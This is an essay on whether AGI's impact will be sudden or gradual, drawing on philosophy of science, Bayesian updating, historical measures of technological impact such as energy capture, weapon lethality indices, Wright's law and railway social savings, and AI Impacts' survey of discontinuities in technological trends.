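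Fodor and Kim argued about whether psychology reduces to physics. Neither drew conclusions about technology, so extending their arguments to it should be judged on its own merits. If the extension is sound, a thousand technologies that started weakly could be like a thousand pieces of jadeite, with AGI as the first piece of nephrite, or like a thousand payments, with AGI as a new currency.

### When a regularity carries over

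Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, uses this as a simple case of a rule that chemistry can explain. Sour things contain hydrogen ions, which react with the soda to release carbon dioxide. A cook who has only used vinegar can count on lemon juice to work because it contains the ions too. Someone who knows Gresham's law can make a similar inference about a new currency, provided that its users also like to keep the more valuable of two coins and have to accept both coins at face value.

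Both rules carry over to a new case because their cause is present there. One cause is chemical and the other is a human motive, but the inference is the same. This suggests a test for comparisons between technologies: a regularity found in past technologies carries over to a new one to the extent that the cause of the regularity is present in the new one.

The test also shows why a varied record can be better evidence than a long one. Suppose a customer buys fifty stones from one shop, and all of them are green even though they are unrelated minerals. Nothing about the minerals explains this, so she suspects that the owner only stocks green stones. She can now expect the next stone from that shop to be green even if she has never heard of the mineral, but she has learned nothing about the shop next door. Similarly, if telegraphs, drugs and aircraft all started weakly despite working in completely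 different ways, the likely cause is how people develop technologies. This is the best argument for Shah's unknown cause, but it applies to AI only if the people who develop AI work under similar limits.

Block comes closest to discussing this. In reply to Kim, he points out that some forces, including deliberate design, make physically different things alike. Pens differ in their materials and how they work, but designers make sure that none dissolves in ink. He expects such similarities to be fairly superficial, and remarks that there are "no deep scientific laws of pens". Rosenberg, another philosopher, notes that natural selection picks variants by only some of their effects. Buyers choose products in much the same way, so products that meet the same demand can differ in everything the buyers didn't check.

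Block adds that laws of nature limit the ways of doing anything difficult. He calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups think and talk in Disney's films, while in the real world anything that thinks needs more structure than a teacup. If only a few designs can think, they may have a lot in common. If this argument extends to AI, it would support Bensinger's choice to compare AGI with humans, at least for what AGI can do.

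The two causes Christiano gave in 2021 apply to AI only under certain conditions. The first, the work needed to make something valuable, depends on how fast people can find and fix problems, so it applies to AI for as long as people do most of the research. If AI systems took over the research, the record of human engineering would become a much weaker guide. The second, competition for large rewards, is present wherever many people know about a reward and are looking for it. That includes improvements to well-known methods of building AI, but not a method that nobody has thought of.

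Ngo's point about bias applies most easily to AI, since the same sort of people are making the forecasts. But it can only correct a forecast already made by other means, and only if we know which way the bias runs. Karnofsky's point about start-ups applies in part. Some bold claims fail because founders exaggerate to attract investors, and this matters for AI only if the person making the claim has a similar motive. Others fail because the engineering was harder than it looked, which could easily happen with AI.

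Comparisons of sheer physical effect fare worst on this test. Nothing that limits the size of boats also limits the energy in an atomic nucleus. The critic who raised the problem of boundaries gave a similar example. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a giant machine that smashes particles together, would destroy the Earth, and nobody could have settled the matter by comparing its cost with the size of the world economy. Christiano replied that he was predicting fairly continuous and predictable growth in the performance of AI systems, and had not claimed that AI was safe or even that the risk would emerge gradually. The causes he named are at least relevant to this narrower claim.

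### How far should the details move the estimate?

Even if AI shares the causes behind the historical pattern, a forecaster will also know things about AI in particular. Bayes' rule, the method behind the earlier examples with odds, combines the two:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if impact is sudden) ÷ P(evidence if impact is gradual)*

The numbers that follow are purely illustrative. Suppose a forecaster takes Shah's 5 per cent as her starting point, which is odds of 1 to 19. She then learns something about AI that she considers ten times as likely if its impact will be sudden as if it will be gradual. Her odds rise to 10 to 19, which is a probability of 10/29, or about 34 per cent. Other ratios give other answers:

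| How many times likelier the evidence is if impact is sudden | Chance of sudden impact, starting from 5 per cent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | about 10% |
| 10 | about 34% |
| 19 | 50% |
| 100 | about 84% |

Shah and Bensinger could both start at 5 per cent and reach very different estimates. Shah saw no detail about AI that should change his estimate much, which amounts to a ratio near 1. Bensinger's ratio would be very large, because he thought AI's likeness to humans made the record of other technologies almost irrelevant. Most of their dispute is about this ratio. More examples like steam engines and telescopes can't settle it, because they already went into the starting figure.

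Evidence about AGI produces a large ratio only if one side expects it and the other doesn't. Mastering a subject such as biochemistry would be impressive, but gradualists also expect AI to do this eventually, so it is about equally likely on both views and the ratio is close to 1. Suppose instead that researchers found that AI systems were useless at science until they had one last component, and excellent once they had it. A forecaster might give this finding a 50 per cent chance if impact will be sudden and a 5 per cent chance if it will be gradual, which is a ratio of ten.

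Evidence can also lower the estimate. If researchers instead saw a long series of systems, each slightly more useful to scientists than the one before, the same forecaster might reverse the two probabilities. Her odds would then fall from 1 to 19 to 1 to 190, and the chance of sudden impact would drop to about 0.5 per cent.

Christiano's remarks about "boring" years suggest a check on large ratios. He pointed out that batteries, solar panels and microscopes improve unremarkably year after year. Yudkowsky presumably expects this too, since he isn't constantly surprised by it. So his reason for expecting something different from AGI must be a fact about AGI that isn't equally true of batteries. If a forecaster's evidence would also have led her to predict a sudden leap in batteries, she has set the ratio too high.

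She can also go wrong by counting one piece of evidence twice. Suppose she decides that AI resembles the human brain and multiplies her odds by ten, then decides that AI will be able to reason as broadly as people do and multiplies by ten again. Her estimate in the table would then be about 84 per cent. But if she expects broad reasoning only because of the resemblance to the brain, the second observation adds almost nothing, and her estimate should stay near 34 per cent.

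## Can the impact of different technologies be put on one scale?

Shah's figure of 1 in 20 depends on the assumption that someone could go through a list of past technologies and mark those that caused a sudden jump in something people care about. If the list includes telegraphs, drugs and aircraft, she needs a measure that applies to all of them. Scholars have tried energy, killing power, unit cost and money. All four have been useful, but for narrower purposes than comparing impact in general.

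### Energy

In 1943 the American anthropologist Leslie White proposed that, other things being equal, a culture's level of development varies directly with the energy each person harnesses in a year. In a fuller version from 1949, he added that culture also advances when people use the same energy more efficiently, but he still considered energy the primary factor and tools merely the means of using it. Freitas (1979) quotes the 1949 version at the head of a chapter on energy and culture in *Xenology*, a book about extraterrestrial civilisations. Energy is attractive as a common scale because a kilocalorie is the same in ancient Rome, in modern Chicago and on another planet.

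In *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), the historian Ian Morris estimated "energy capture" per person, which includes food, animal feed, firewood, wind and water power, and fossil fuels. For the most developed part of the West, his estimates are about 4,000 kilocalories per day near the end of the last ice age, 31,000 at the time of the emperor Augustus, 38,000 in 1800, 92,000 in 1900 and 230,000 in 2000. The recent jump is easy to see in slides of his data from the Hoover Institution (2023), where the axis goes up to 35,000 kilocalories on the chart that ends in 1500 and 250,000 on the one that ends in 2000.

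The two largest increases in these figures match the two changes that historians usually treat as the largest. By Augustus's time, farming societies used nearly eight times as much energy as hunter-gatherers had. Inventions over the next 1,800 years added less than a quarter to that amount, and then people multiplied it by six in two centuries by burning fossil fuels.

Energy use is a much worse measure for single technologies than for whole societies, because nobody can divide a society's total among its inventions. Early steam engines burned coal, but they also pumped water out of mines so that people could dig more coal, and it is unclear how much of the extra energy to credit to the engine and how much to the mine. Smallpox vaccination took hardly any energy and saved a great many lives. American energy use per head peaked in the 1970s, so on this measure the personal computer and the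 internet arrived during a long period of stagnation.

A household that replaces its old light bulbs with LEDs gets the same light for roughly a sixth of the electricity, so it is better off even though it captures less energy. White's clause about efficiency covers this case, but efficiency, unlike energy, has no common unit across technologies. Engineers measure the efficiency of a lamp in light per watt and that of a car in kilometres per litre, and no physical rule converts one into the other.

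It is also unclear how much high energy use causes development and how much it results from it, since people who become rich for other reasons buy more heating and travel. According to *Culture and Energy Usage*, even proponents of energy theories of culture emphasise the problem of whether a society can manipulate its energy use, by what means, and to what effect.

Morris's index of social development combines energy capture per head, organisation, information technology and war-making capacity, according to Princeton University Press's page for *The Measure of Civilization*. To add these up, he had to decide how much information technology counts as equal to a given amount of energy. He gave all four parts the same maximum score, which is a reasonable choice but not one he could have found by measurement. When one society scores higher on some parts and another scores higher on the rest,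 their ranking can depend on that choice.

### Killing power

Weapons ought to be easier to compare than inventions in general. They share a purpose, and armies count their casualties. The US Army commissioned an attempt at a common measure, the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964). Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel who directed the organisation, worked out the method. Dupuy, in *Quantification of Factors Related to Weapon Lethality*, multiplied six factors:

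*lethality = shots per hour × targets per shot × chance that a hit disables × range factor × accuracy × reliability*

The range factor is 1 plus the square root of the range in thousands of yards. An ordinary bow has a range of 100 yards, which gives a factor of 1 + √0.1, or 1.316. With 100 shots an hour, one target per shot and the other factors at 0.2, 0.8 and 0.95, the bow scores 20. The arquebus, an early hand-held gun, had the same range. Its hits were far more likely to disable a target, but it fired only 25 shots an hour and was inaccurate and unreliable, so it scores 10. One of the first guns was therefore half as lethal as the weapon it would replace, which fits Korzekwa's pattern of poor first versions.

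The result depends partly on physical properties of the weapon, such as range and rate of fire, and partly on several choices. Dupuy admitted that he set one constant in the range factor "somewhat arbitrarily and intuitively". He assumed that the targets stand in a mass, each man occupying four square feet. Tanks and aircraft get a bonus equal to the square root of their speed. Later versions of the index use other values. A mid-nineteenth-century rifle scores 154 in the 1964 study and 102 in *Handbook on Ground Forces Attrition in Modern Warfare* (Dupuy, Brinkerhoff and colleagues, 1986).

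In the later table, a sword or other hand weapon scores 23, a First World War machine gun 3,463, and a 20-kiloton nuclear bomb exploding in the air 49,086,000. By this measure, the bomb is about two million times as lethal as the sword. Lethality does not rise in proportion to energy, even between bombs of the same type. A one-megaton bomb releases 50 times as much energy as the 20-kiloton one but scores only 14 times as high.

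The lethality of weapons has risen two-million-fold since 1600, but the share of soldiers killed or wounded per day of battle has fallen. Someone in 1600 who knew only that lethality would rise might have expected much heavier losses. Around 1630, winners lost about 15 per cent of their men in a day of battle and losers about 30 per cent. American divisions in the Second World War lost about 1 per cent a day.

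Dupuy and colleagues attribute most of the decline to soldiers spreading out. In antiquity, an army of 100,000 men covered about one square kilometre, or ten square metres per man. By the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, each man had 35,000 square metres. The handbook also divides the total lethality of the weapons in a typical army of 100,000 by the area the army occupied. Some results appear below. The casualty figures for the Napoleonic Wars are for winners and losers around 1812, and the others are for American divisions in combat.

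| War | Square metres per soldier | Lethality per square metre | Casualties per day of battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 200 | 0.27 | 15–20% |
| American Civil War | 257.5 | 0.55 | 13% |
| First World War | 2,475 | 0.94 | 4% |
| Second World War | 27,500 | 0.47 | about 1% |

Spreading out can't alone explain why casualty rates fell, because an army in the Second World War faced more lethality per square metre than one of Napoleon's, yet lost men at less than a tenth of the rate. Lawrence, in *Dispersion versus Lethality*, adds that soldiers also fought at longer distances and made more use of cover, and concludes that these changes, together with dispersion, outweighed the growth in firepower. The Dupuy Institute explains that Dupuy had a second, "operational" index for comparing weapons across history, so he did not consider the theoretical score enough for this.

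The fall in casualties is not the impact of the weapons, because even fewer soldiers would have died if they had spread out and taken cover while their enemies still had muskets. Whether casualties fell also depends on the period counted. American troops lost 4 per cent of their strength a day in the battles of the First World War, against 13 per cent in the Civil War. But the First World War battles went on for weeks, and over a year the troops lost 52.9 per cent, against 24.3 per cent in the Civil War.

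A weapon's score is also a poor guide to how much it changed warfare. In the 1850s and 1860s, armies replaced the round musket ball with a pointed bullet for rifles, which raised the infantryman's effective range from under 200 metres to over 1,000. The rifle's index score rose only from 36 to 102, but casualty rates doubled and bayonet charges became suicidal. Dupuy and colleagues consider the new bullet the most significant change in weapon lethality in military history, judged by immediate effect on tactics and casualties. The machine gun, which scores 34 times as high as the new rifle, had a less dramatic effect on casualty rates.

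The index leaves out the field telephone because it had no lethality. Before 1850, artillery caused 40 to 50 per cent of battle casualties. After riflemen gained the range to shoot the gunners, its share fell to between 8 and 10 per cent. In the two world wars it rose to more than half, mainly because of the telephone, according to the handbook. Gunners could now hide behind a hill while one observer told them by telephone where their shells were landing.

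The 1964 study drew a similar conclusion about weapons in general. Until the atomic bomb, no new weapon had changed the balance of power by itself. Commanders changed it by finding new tactics, and armies usually took 15 to 20 years just to adopt a workable weapon.

The bomb looked like an exception, but some people denied that it was one. They pointed out that a pope had banned the crossbow and that early observers had thought the machine gun would make war impossible, and they expected soldiers to get used to nuclear weapons in the same way. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization answered that this assumes a law of nature that applies to all weapons, however powerful, and that we have no assurance from history that such a law exists. This answer closely resembles Bensinger's argument about AI, even though the organization had just placed all these weapons on one numerical scale.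 The two positions are consistent because a common scale only records past cases and doesn't imply that the next case will continue the pattern.

### Unit cost

Forecasters have had more success with cost. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making an aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. In symbols:

*C(Q) = C₁ × Q^(−b)*

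*C₁* is the cost of the first unit, *Q* is the total number made so far, and *b* measures how quickly the makers learn. Each doubling of *Q* cuts the unit cost by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b), which is 20 per cent when *b* is 0.322. Suppose the first aircraft costs $1,000,000. The second then costs $800,000, the fourth $640,000 and the eighth $512,000. Building seven more aircraft after the first cuts the cost almost in half, but halving it again takes about 60 more. After ten doublings, the 1,024th aircraft costs about $107,000.

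The best-known alternative is a generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year rather than with each doubling of total output. It is named after Gordon Moore's prediction about the number of transistors on a chip. The two laws are hard to tell apart when production grows at a steady rate. If total output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20 per cent, costs fall by about 10.6 per cent a year, so both laws fit.

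Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on the costs of 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data available at some past date and checking it against what happened. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was "not far behind" (abstract, quoted in *Technological Parasitism*, 2019). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two laws usually made similar errors in the same direction.

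Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far anyone should trust such forecasts. They assumed that the logarithm of cost, *y*, moves each year by a steady trend *μ* plus a random shock *n*:

*yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ*

All 53 technologies in their data follow this same equation, each with its own trend and typical size of shock. Because the shocks add up over time, forecasts are less accurate further into the future. Most of the records were short, often only 15 or 20 data points. By pooling them, the researchers could estimate how large the errors usually are after five or ten years, and so give a margin of error for a single technology's forecast. They estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Trends do sometimes change suddenly in their data, but not often enough to make the forecasts useless.

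This success counts against a strong reading of Bensinger's argument. Solar modules and the other technologies in the sample work in different ways, and the forecasts used no information about those differences. Yet experience with one set of technologies helped the researchers forecast another. Reasoning about the mechanism does not always do better. Farmer and Lafond report that expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. They recommend using both methods side by side.

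But the history of other technologies supplies only part of such a forecast. The price of coal, adjusted for inflation, has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. The cost of nuclear electricity has generally risen, by a factor of two or three. In 2013 dollars, the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, a factor of 2,330. Studying coal would not have revealed the trend for solar. A forecaster has to estimate a technology's trend from its own record and use other technologies to judge how wrong that estimate might be. If the technology has no record yet, as with an AI system unlike any that exists, there is no trend to extrapolate.

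Farmer and Lafond chose unit cost because they had data on it and could compare it across technologies. But they compare the technologies' rates of improvement, not their impact. Coal powered much of the industrial revolution without getting cheaper over the long run, while solar modules became hundreds of times cheaper before they supplied more than a tiny share of the world's electricity. A ranking of energy sources by rate of improvement would put coal near the bottom, even though its historical impact is larger than solar's.

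Space launch is a more recent example. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that launch costs have followed Wright's law almost perfectly. If the mass sent into orbit keeps growing by 13.3 per cent a year, the cost of launching a kilogram should fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. That forecast is useful to anyone planning a satellite, but a forecaster who wants to predict how cheaper launches will change life on Earth also needs to know what people would put in orbit at that price.

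A fall in price matters more when people buy a lot of the product. If the price of matches halves, a household that spends $2 a year on them saves $1. If the price of heating halves, the same household may save $1,000. Economists who want to measure impact therefore multiply the saving per unit by the quantity bought.

### What were American railways worth?

The simplest measure of this kind is called social saving:

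*social saving = (cost without the technology − cost with it) × quantity*

The social saving is a version of the formula for impact, *I(f, w)*, with money as the standard of value, so the result again depends on what "without" means. Suppose that farmers send a million tons of grain to market by rail at $10 a ton. If the next best route costs $15 a ton, the social saving is $5 million. If engineers could have built canals that lowered the cost of the alternative to $12 a ton, the saving is only $2 million.

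The quantity sent also depends on the alternative. At $15 a ton, farmers might have sent only 600,000 tons, losing $5 on each, or $3 million. The other 400,000 tons were worth sending at $10 but not at $15, so not sending them costs between nothing and $5 a ton. If the average is $2.50, that adds $1 million, for a total loss of $4 million. Holding the quantity fixed at 1 million tons gives $5 million, which exaggerates the saving.

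The economic historian Robert Fogel applied the method in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) to test many historians' view that railways were indispensable to American growth. He imagined the United States of 1890 without railways and worked out what it would have cost to move the same farm goods by wagon, river and canal. Freight rates were often lower by boat than by train, but he added the costs that the rates left out, such as spoiled cargo, extra trips by wagon, and the larger stocks that merchants would have needed because boats were slow and canals froze in winter.

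Even so, Fogel estimated that the loss from moving farm goods without railways would have been about 2.7 per cent of gross national product, less than the economy of the time grew in a typical year. He also thought that Americans without railways would have dug more canals and improved their roads, making the loss smaller still. He concluded that no single innovation, including the railway, had been vital to American growth in the nineteenth century.

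Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck returned to the question in 2016, in *Railroads and American Economic Growth: A "Market Access" Approach*. A new railway line also affects counties it doesn't pass through, so simply comparing counties with and without a railway would mislead. A county may gain when its neighbour gets a station, or lose trade to it. Donaldson and Hornbeck therefore calculated the cheapest route between every pair of counties and used these routes to work out each county's "market access", which is high when the county can trade cheaply with many people elsewhere. Then they estimated how farmland prices had changed as market access improved between 1870 and 1890. They expected much of the benefit of cheap transport to end up in the price of land, because land can't move.

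Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60 per cent. This looks far larger than Fogel's result because it is a share of farmland value, not of the whole economy. A year's return on the lost value comes to only about 3.2 per cent of gross national product.

The two studies disagree more about the alternatives than about the totals. Fogel saw the canals he proposed as a good substitute for many of the lines, but Donaldson and Hornbeck found that they would have made up for only about 13 per cent of the loss. The two totals are still close because Fogel's main estimate did not rely on those canals.

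*Growth Off the Rails* (2024), by Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg, studies manufacturing and puts the loss from removing the railways much higher still, at roughly a quarter of the economy's output. Most of the difference comes from an assumption about what happens outside transport.

Fogel's method counts only the money saved on freight. In an economy without waste, that is close to correct. Each factory would hire workers until one more worker added exactly as much value as she was paid. If cheaper freight then led a factory to hire someone from elsewhere, the economy would gain nothing extra, because she would have been just as productive in her old job.

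Factories often stop hiring while an extra worker would still add more than they cost, because they can't borrow enough or are keeping prices high. Suppose an extra worker costs $400 a year and adds goods worth $500. If railways give factories more customers and they hire 10,000 people who were adding only $400 each in their old jobs, the economy gains $1 million a year on top of any saving on freight. Hornbeck and Rotemberg used census records of what factories spent and sold to estimate the gap between what extra labour, capital and materials add and what they cost. They found that the gaps were large and that factories expanded where railways improved their access to markets.

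The extra gain depends on where the workers and materials come from. If the 10,000 people leave other factories with the same $100 gap, those factories lose what the new ones gain. The method is also harder to check than Fogel's, since nobody can directly observe what one more worker would have added. I would not read the three results as measurements of one quantity, because the two smaller ones concern agriculture and the largest includes manufacturing.

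Historians know where the tracks ran, what the freight cost and what the factories sold, yet estimates of the railways' impact rise from about 3 per cent to about 25 per cent when researchers count more of the economy and allow for waste in it. Some economists forecast AI's effect on productivity in a similar way, by multiplying cost savings by quantities. They also have to decide how to account for spillovers, but without records like these to work from.

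Measuring impact in money also leaves out harm to people who have no say in the price. The cotton gin greatly reduced the cost of cleaning cotton, so its social saving was large. It also made cotton so profitable that planters extended slavery across the American South. An economist who counts only the cost of cleaning cotton misses the expansion of slavery, which most people would now consider the more important effect.

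### Ranking without a unit

Some claims about AI's impact don't require putting a number on it. In 2016 Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as, roughly, AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term describes AI by its effects on the world, however it works, so a system could be transformative without being AGI.

Karnofsky also offered more concrete tests. Under one, AI would count if it could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, for about what it costs to employ people. Because this test measures capability, researchers could in principle check it before the wider effects arrived. His main definition is about impact, and it assumes that people can at least tell whether one change was bigger than another.

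People can rank technologies by impact without a physical scale or any unit. In 1812 the mineralogist Friedrich Mohs ranked minerals by which could scratch which. Diamond scratches corundum and corundum scratches topaz, so diamond comes first of the three and topaz last. The gap in hardness between diamond and corundum is much larger than the gap between corundum and topaz, but his ranks do not show this.

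Minerals can be ranked by hardness with a scratch test, but technologies are harder to rank by impact because there are many ways to measure it. Unless the measures all agree, the order depends on how we weight them. The industrial revolution changed energy use, incomes, population and life expectancy far more than the zip fastener did, so it ranks higher under any weighting. The machine gun ranks above the field telephone on lethality, but perhaps not on its effect on battles. Another invention worth 10 per cent of American output in 1890 would rank above the railway on Fogel's estimate and below it on Hornbeck and Rotemberg's.

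Karnofsky's threshold avoids many of these disputes because it is so high. Output per person in the industrialised countries has risen more than tenfold since 1800. Even without an exact scale, an AI that raised it by 5 per cent and changed little else would clearly fall short, while few people would say that of an AI that ended most paid work within a generation. Cases in between would still be hard, such as an AI that doubled incomes but left politics and daily life much as they were.

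A forecaster can't average the ranks of past technologies or extend them along a trend line, as she could with measurements. She also can't get a useful base rate from a class with two members. The ranking also leaves out speed. Farming and industry both count as revolutions, though farming took thousands of years to spread across the world and industry took more than a century.

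## How often have past technologies broken their trends?

A forecaster can ask whether technologies improved suddenly even if she can't say which of them changed the world more. She compares each one only with its own past, so she can measure ships in tons and explosives in energy per kilogram, and express the size of any jump as the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts spent several years collecting such jumps. Its collection is a natural place to look for a real figure to replace the 1 in 20 that Shah made up for the sake of argument.

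### How the researchers looked for jumps

According to AI Impacts' account of its methods, the researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have advanced suddenly. They collected these by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They then looked for a quantity with usable historical records for each suggestion, and set aside many for which they found none. This left 38 trends in 21 areas. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another, but the percentages are shares of 38.

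The researchers were looking for jumps, so they found more than a random sample would contain. They describe the frequencies they found as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

Superconductors are a real example of this measurement. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and physicists had raised the record temperature by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1986 they found a ceramic that worked at around 30 kelvin, roughly the limit according to the accepted theory. A year later, they found a related ceramic that worked at just over 90 kelvin. At the earlier rate, that gain of about 60 kelvin would have taken 60 ÷ 0.41, or about 146 years. It took one year, so the discontinuity is about 145 years. AI Impacts uses more exact temperatures and calculates 140 years.

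Because the method subtracts the years that have passed, a trend can stall for a century and then make up all the missing progress in a day without counting as a discontinuity, though people alive on that day might well call it one.

The result also depends on which curve the researcher fits to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Assuming steady growth, it was about 400 years ahead of the trend for Royal Navy warships. But the warships' growth was accelerating, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. AI Impacts normally fits a straight line or an exponential curve, so it reports the larger figure. To limit such problems, it calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judged that the new point clearly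 departed from the earlier trend.

### What they found

Ten events caused robust discontinuities equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The descriptions below come from AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) and the group's later results.

| Event | Date | What jumped | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
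| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
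| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | energy per kilogram of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor | 1987 | highest working temperature | 140 |

Another 53 events caused smaller or less certain jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one jump that was both large and robust, and 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years.

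These shares cover a trend's whole recorded history, which for buildings is thousands of years. AI forecasters usually have narrower questions. To estimate the chance of a jump next year, they can use the average yearly rate of large robust jumps, about 0.1 per cent. If the question is whether AI will pass a particular level, such as human level, during a jump, a better figure is 14 per cent, the average share of a trend's total progress that came from such jumps.

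Both figures can be right. Suppose a measure rises slowly from 0 to 86 over 999 years, then jumps to 100 in the next year. The jump takes up 0.1 per cent of the time but accounts for 14 per cent of the progress, so a level chosen at random between 0 and 100 has a 14 per cent chance of falling within the jump.

Both figures need adjusting before they are applied to AI. They are biased upward because they come from trends that people had suggested because they looked jumpy. The yearly figure may also be biased downward for modern conditions, since it averages over many centuries with poor records, and most of the jumps came after 1800.

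Grace also noticed that discontinuities tend to come with changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. After the ceramic superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41 before. She calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a discontinuity should expect progress to stay faster than it was before.

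### Most of the jumps were in features

AI Impacts sorted its measures by how closely they capture the purpose of the work. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is good to have but isn't the main point. A performance proxy, such as the amount of cotton one worker gins in a day, roughly captures the purpose. A value proxy, such as the price of books, roughly captures the net worth of the activity, including its costs.

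The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. For discontinuities of more than a century of progress, the averages were 2 and 0.3. The six performance proxies for products had two discontinuities in total, both of less than a century.

The averages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because AI Impacts counted some discontinuities several times. It tracked four overlapping records of the height of structures, with between five and eight discontinuities in each, and two records of the size of British warships, with eleven and six. These six trends account for at least 37 of the 88 discontinuities in the study. Counting trends is safer than counting discontinuities, and it still shows a large difference. Thirteen of the 16 product features had at least one discontinuity, compared with seven of the other 22 measures.

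This matters for Bensinger's argument because impact is a difference in things people care about. A value proxy tracks that difference much more closely than a feature does, though it can still leave out harm to bystanders. If a forecaster uses the share of trends with jumps as her base rate for sudden impact, she is therefore mostly counting sudden changes in size, height and speed.

Some of the record-breakers were nearly useless. By many measures, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but too few people wanted to go, so it sailed the Atlantic instead. It never filled its holds and lost money for years. When it hit a rock, no dry dock in the United States was big enough for the repairs. Its owners sold it in 1864. Its main success was laying the second transatlantic telegraph cable.

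The German army used the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians by shelling the city from 75 miles away. Its shells reached a height of about 42 kilometres, but they were small, the barrel needed frequent replacement, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Grace suggests that engineers could have built such a gun earlier but had no good reason to. If so, the jump in height came more from a change in military demand than from an advance in engineering.

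Korzekwa explained poor first versions by arguing that engineers tend to sacrifice other qualities to reach a milestone. This tendency also helps to explain why features jump more often than value. The crew of the first non-stop transatlantic flight took the shortest reasonable route in a stripped-down bomber and crash-landed in Ireland. This greatly increased the speed of crossing the ocean, but nobody could have run an airline that way. In such cases, a measure that includes comfort, safety and cost changes much less than speed alone, because the losses partly cancel the gain.

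Penicillin was far more useful than the Paris Gun, but it did not break the trend in American deaths from syphilis. AI Impacts found that deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used the drug widely. Penicillin doesn't seem to have been much more effective than the earlier treatment for patients who took the full course, but treatment with it was far less unpleasant, so more patients could be treated properly. A measure that included the suffering caused by treatment might have shown a larger change, but Grace found no ready figures for that. The earlier drug had been a great improvement on mercury, so she doubts this measure would have jumped either. The researchers checked only syphilis, so penicillin may still have caused a jump in the treatment of some other infection.

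AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 put the weight of cotton ginned per worker 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but the data are too poor to be sure. American cotton production was already growing extremely fast before Whitney's machine and seems to have continued on the same path after it. People kept using other methods of ginning for at least sixty years. Ginning as a whole may have mattered enormously to the spread of cotton, but Whitney's machine probably mattered less than its fame suggests.

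When Korzekwa looked into the years before a famous invention, he often found lesser-known advances that made the supposed jump much smaller. Chemists had two other industrial processes for fixing nitrogen, from 1910 and 1912, before the Haber process, which usually gets the credit. Explosive flashes had produced extremely intense light in the 1940s, well before the laser. He suggests this may simply be because technology was accelerating throughout this period, so almost any invention would have followed a burst of progress.

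### How steady progress can cause a jump

Four of the ten large jumps were in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. An ocean is an unusual obstacle because a vehicle that gets only most of the way across is useless, so engineers may improve a new method for years before it can set a record there.

The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If the Flyer had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little for AI Impacts to count as a break in the trend. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing is about 1,600 miles. Engineers improved both the range and the speed of aircraft over the next 16 years, but the gains in speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until 1919, when an aircraft finally had enough range. It crossed about four times as fast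 as the best liner, because the new record reflected all 16 years of progress at once.

For missiles, the physics almost guarantees a jump. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so like a thrown stone it must start fast to go far. If we ignore the air and the curve of the Earth, the slowest launch that reaches a distance *R* is at 45 degrees, and the missile's speed over the ground is:

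*v = √(gR ÷ 2)*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For the 1,600 miles across the Atlantic, *v* is about 3,550 metres per second, or 6,900 knots, close to Grace's figure of 7,000. The fastest earlier entry in AI Impacts' record is a 1945 aircraft that flew at 288 knots. Even if rocket engineers had improved their missiles only slightly each year, the first one to cross the ocean would still have been more than twenty times as fast as that aircraft.

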